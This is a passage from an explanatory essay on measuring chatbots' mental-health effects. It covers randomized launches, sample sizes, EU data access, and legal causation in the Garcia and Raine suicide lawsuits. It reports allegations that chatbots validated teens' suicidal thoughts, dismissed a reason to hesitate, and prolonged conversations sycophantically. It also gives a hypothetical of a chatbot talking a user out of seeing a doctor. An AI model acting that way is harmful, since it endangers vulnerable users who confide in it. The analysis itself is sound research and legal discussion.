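In the published figures, signs of loneliness seem to have risen by only about 3% among Replika users, relative to their earlier level, while falling by 30% to 47% in the control groups. Most of the estimated harm therefore comes from improvement in the control groups. That could mean Replika kept its users from recovering, or that the control groups were returning to normal after an unusual year.

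The start date is also a problem. The researchers looked for Replika users in posts from January 2023 onwards, and activity on the forums quadrupled that February, after the company removed erotic role-play. Some people may have first posted there because they were already upset about losing a companion. Replika forums are also a natural place to write about loneliness, and by definition nobody in the study had posted in one before their start date. The study by Yuan and colleagues is better evidence than a one-time survey and justifies further research, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of Replika's effects.

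### Launching features at random

Companies can run much cleaner tests than past events provide. They often release a feature to some users before others, and if they choose the order at random, the users still waiting form a control group. For example, a random half of a chatbot's users might get memory in March and the rest in June. If the two groups differed in loneliness in May by more than chance would explain, the difference would be an effect of memory. Nobody loses a companion in such a test, and those still waiting may not know the feature exists.

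A launch without random assignment is harder to interpret. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) studies the arrival of an AI agent on a Chinese mental health platform, using a rival platform for comparison. It measures the effect on human counsellors' activity, not on the health of people seeking help.

Some exposures are impossible to impose, because a company can't force people to take a break. It can randomly *encourage* some of them, for example with a message at midnight suggesting that they stop for the night. Many will ignore it, so researchers scale up the difference between the groups, as Allcott and colleagues did to allow for people who went back to Facebook early:

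effect on people who respond = effect of the encouragement ÷ extra share of people who respond

If the messages led an extra 10% of users to stop earlier and lowered the group's average loneliness by 0.01 SD, the effect on those who stopped earlier because of the messages would be 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1 SD. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) applies this method to a health chatbot that researchers offered to randomly chosen patients. Only 17.1% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, and the estimated effects on users were about five times the effects of the offer. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba, the ratio was about four.

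The division is valid only if the message affects sleep solely by getting people to stop chatting. It would fail if some users felt judged by the message, kept chatting and slept badly because of it. The result also applies only to people who respond to a gentle suggestion, which may exclude students who chat until two every night.

### Hundreds of thousands of users

Random assignment doesn't make rare harms common. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has a crisis during a test, and that a new feature doubles this to 2 in 10,000. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

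(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.0002. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The answer is about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 altogether. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 24 crises in one group and 47 in the other. At the rate of first psychotic episodes assumed earlier, 27 per 100,000 people a year, a test would have to run for more than four months to reach even the lower of these risks.

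A test that only encourages users to stop requires far more people. If late-night use doubles the risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and a message gets only 10% of late-night users to stop, the risk in the encouraged group falls from 2 to 1.9 in 10,000. Detecting that difference would take about 31 million people per group. ChatGPT might have enough users, but Character.AI, with about 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024, would not.

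The company would also need to know who became ill. OpenAI can search many conversations automatically, and Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications. But a warmer chatbot may lead people to confide more, so signs of distress could increase even if users' health stayed the same. Hospital records would be a better measure, but connecting them to chatbot accounts would require users' consent or strong legal protection.

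### Who can get the data

Outside researchers can survey users, collect public posts or ask people to donate their chat logs, but only the chatbot companies have complete usage records and know which users received which version on which day.

The European Union's Digital Services Act could open some of these records. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the act, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

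The act gives researchers two routes to data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The first covers public information, which is little help in studying private conversations. Under the second, a national regulator vets researchers, who can then request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These include risks to mental health, according to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*.

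It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT researchers will be able to study. OpenAI gave the Commission user numbers only for ChatGPT's search feature, and Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* discusses whether to treat that feature separately from the rest of the chatbot. The Commission later designated ChatGPT itself, which favours treating the chatbot as a whole. But nobody has yet tested whether a request could cover records of late-night emotional conversations.

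Most companion apps are too small to fall under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that these rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Replika had about 30 million registered users worldwide in 2024. A chatbot built into a service that the Commission has already designated may also fall under these rules, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*.

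The act lets researchers request existing data but not order a company to run an experiment. Records of past launches could still be very useful. If OpenAI released a model to users in random order, a researcher would need only the release dates and a few totals, such as how many people in each group were chatting at three in the morning. These totals reveal much less than the conversations, which may contain diagnoses, confessions and details about relatives who never agreed to share them. Privacy is a concern even with public posts, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that people who write about grief on an open forum may not expect researchers to analyse their posts.

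Randomly delaying a feature for some users is easiest to defend when a company can't give it to everyone at once, or when nobody knows whether it helps. Deliberately making a chatbot more flattering to see whether more users become delusional would be indefensible. The many tests that companies run to increase use fall between these cases, and they often don't measure anyone's health. Adding a few questions about sleep and loneliness to such a test would reveal harm that the company might otherwise miss, as long as someone independent could see the answers and stop the test if one group got worse.

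## Whether a chatbot caused one person's harm

Trials and natural experiments estimate how a chatbot affects a group, but a bereaved parent or a judge wants to know whether it harmed one particular person. Lawyers and epidemiologists call this specific causation, and they distinguish it from general causation, which is whether chatbots can cause that kind of harm at all.

Courts need to know both whether a product can cause a kind of harm and whether it caused this person's harm. Smoking can cause lung cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour may have come from asbestos. A man may fall ill the day after he starts taking a vitamin, but if the vitamin cannot cause that illness, even a perfect record of his week won't help his case. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will probably be decided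 on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

One person's chats can raise two specific causal questions, and the answers could differ. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother and himself. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to his mother's death, and a federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

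Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, she says he began to change in 2023. He quit the basketball team, his grades dropped and he shut himself in his room. In Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, her lawyers blame the app for this decline and for severe sleep loss.

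Garcia alleges that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had sexual conversations with her son. In one exchange quoted in her complaint, the chatbot asked whether he had been considering suicide. When he mentioned a reason for hesitating, it replied that this was not a good reason. She also alleges that he died moments after his last exchange with it.

Character.AI's main reported defence was about free speech, not causation. The company compared the case to a 1980s lawsuit over an Ozzy Osbourne song that a boy's parents blamed for his suicide. But the song could not have asked the boy a question or responded to his answer. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

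In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she let all but one of the claims proceed. She did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. As The Dispatch explains, a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the plaintiff could win.

The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, and there is no sign that they reopened it. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the settlement is not evidence about causation either.

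### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue that his death resulted from a change in OpenAI's rules. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT must refuse any discussion of suicide with guidance to offer support and crisis resources without ending the conversation. The Raines allege that ChatGPT then validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, kept him talking and gave him practical information. They also say his use grew from less than an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025.

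In a court filing that November, OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed the harm "in whole or in part" on his misuse of ChatGPT, in a passage that PC Gamer quoted.

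No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026 a judge coordinated the case with 11 others, a step OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December the number of coordinated lawsuits had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the law on defective products is stricter.

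The lawyers who asked for coordination blamed ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability, so their case is largely about interactivity. They also asserted that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". No study has established this claim of general causation, and neither the lawsuits nor case reports can establish it.

### The "but for" test

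Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, under which a defendant did not cause a harm that would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test requires comparing Y(1) with Y(0) for a single person. Nobody can make that comparison directly, so a civil court requires only that causation be more likely than not, a probability above 50%. A plaintiff who passes the test can still lose, for example if the harm was not foreseeable.

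The test can compare what happened with what would have happened if Adam had used a different version of ChatGPT, as well as if he had used no chatbot at all. The Raines object to how ChatGPT responded to him, so one relevant comparison is with a version that still refused to discuss suicide. If it had refused, he might have talked to his parents, or he might have gone to another website.

The test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose a woman becomes convinced that her neighbour is listening to her, after a chatbot and an online forum both encourage the idea. If either alone would have convinced her, she would have held the belief without the other, so the test implies that neither caused it. Courts can avoid this result by asking whether each was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

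### A trigger can be a cause

A man with brittle bones slips on a wet shop floor and breaks his hip. He would not have broken it if his bones had been stronger or if the floor had been dry, so the brittle bones and the water both pass the "but for" test and are both causes. Showing that his bones were brittle does not show that the water was harmless, and courts generally hold careless defendants responsible even when the victim was unusually fragile.

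Likewise, Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves show that ChatGPT played no part in his death. According to the complaint, he told the chatbot that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He had therefore lived with such thoughts for about five years, as one would expect if something new triggered the crisis. But ChatGPT need not have been the trigger, because his risk could have been rising for other reasons, and he might have spent more time with the chatbot because he was getting worse. His history matters because it affects how likely he was to die that spring without ChatGPT.

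### From a group's risk to one person's case

If researchers knew how much chatbots raise the risk in a group, they could estimate the probability that a chatbot caused one member's crisis. Suppose that 100 people in a large group of users would have had a crisis this year without a chatbot, and that using one multiplies the risk by R. The group then has 100 × R crises, of which 100 × R − 100 are extra. Dividing the extra crises by the total gives the share due to the chatbot:

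share due to the chatbot = (R − 1) ÷ R

| R | Crises | Extra crises | Share due to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 300 | 75% |

If nothing distinguishes one person from the rest of the group, this share is also the probability that the chatbot caused that person's crisis. Some courts have therefore looked for an R above 2, which makes causation more likely than not. But a smaller R can still mean a great deal of harm. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of a first psychotic episode by 10% (an R of 1.1), thousands more people would fall ill each year. Yet the probability that ChatGPT caused any one user's episode would be only 9%, so no user could win a lawsuit on this figure alone.

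The formula works only if R measures the chatbot's effect on risk. In the invented example of a million users, heavy users had four times as many crises as light users only because of selection. Putting 4 into the formula gives 75%, but the chatbot did not change anyone's risk, so the correct R is 1 and the share is (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0%. If selection had doubled the rate and the chatbot had doubled it again, R would be 2 and the share 50%.

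R can also differ from person to person. Suppose a chatbot adds one percentage point to everyone's yearly risk of a crisis. For a vulnerable person, the risk goes from 2% to 3%, so R is 1.5 and the share is 33%. For someone else, it goes from 0.05% to 1.05%, so R is 21 and the share is 95%. In this example, the chatbot is less likely to have caused the vulnerable person's crisis, but it still could have. If chatbots affected only vulnerable people, the pattern would be reversed. A court would need an R for people like the plaintiff, but there appears to be no sound estimate of R for suicide or psychosis in any group.

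### Harm that comes sooner

Even a correct R can understate how often an exposure causes harm. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that the formula counts only extra cases. It leaves out people who would have been harmed eventually but were harmed sooner because of the exposure.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people would have a crisis this year without a chatbot, and 15 would with one. R is 1.5, so the formula attributes 5 of the 15 crises, or 33%, to the chatbot. But if the chatbot also brought forward 6 of the other 10 crises from autumn to spring, it played a part in 11 of the 15, or 73%. If it had brought forward all 10 and added none, R for the year would be 1 and the formula would give 0%.

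The same problem arises when a chatbot helps some people. If it prevented 5 of the original 10 crises and caused 10 new ones, the total would again be 15. The formula would still give 33%, although the chatbot had caused two thirds of the crises.

The formula therefore gives a minimum, provided that R reflects only the chatbot's effect. Even if R is below 2, the chatbot may be more likely than not to have caused a particular crisis. The true share can't be calculated from the yearly totals, because they don't record how many crises came early.

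Timing matters especially with suicide. Someone who dies sooner loses the time they would otherwise have lived. Suicidal crises also often pass, so a person who gets through one may never die by suicide. A court should not assume that someone would have died by suicide later anyway just because they had been at risk for years.

### What a transcript can add

A transcript is much better evidence than a copy of *Werther* found beside a body, because it records what the person wrote and how the chatbot answered. Sometimes it is the only record of the person's suicidal thoughts. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided such thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

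The order of messages can rule out some explanations of the harm. If a user describes a delusion in the first conversation, the chatbot did not create it, though it may have made it worse. A transcript can also show who raised a subject. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The family alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted. The word count doesn't show who brought up these ideas, but the full logs could. Raising a subject is not necessarily harmful, since doctors ask patients directly about suicide. In the exchange Garcia describes, the more worrying part is how the chatbot responded to her son's answer.

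Both sides can find support in the same transcript. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times over roughly nine months of use. His parents say he sent more than 300 messages in a single day during his final weeks, so those referrals may have been a small share of the replies. A referral also doesn't undo a harmful reply an hour later. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats, which is a good reason to read the whole record.

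A transcript is also an incomplete record of a person's life. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted. The chats can show that he wrote this, but not whom he approached or how they responded.

Above all, a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose the woman who suspects her neighbour writes that she will see a doctor on Monday. The chatbot tells her that the doctor won't believe her, and she replies that she has cancelled the appointment. This exchange is strong evidence that the chatbot's message changed her plans, but it does not show whether she would have kept the appointment if her sister had called that evening, or whether the doctor could have helped.

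Experts could reconstruct part of the missing comparison by giving the conversation up to that point to a version of the chatbot with different rules and seeing how it replies over many runs. If this version nearly always encouraged her to keep the appointment, the original reply would look like a result of the design rather than bad luck. But experts would still have to judge how she would have answered, because the test would produce only the chatbot's side of the new conversation.
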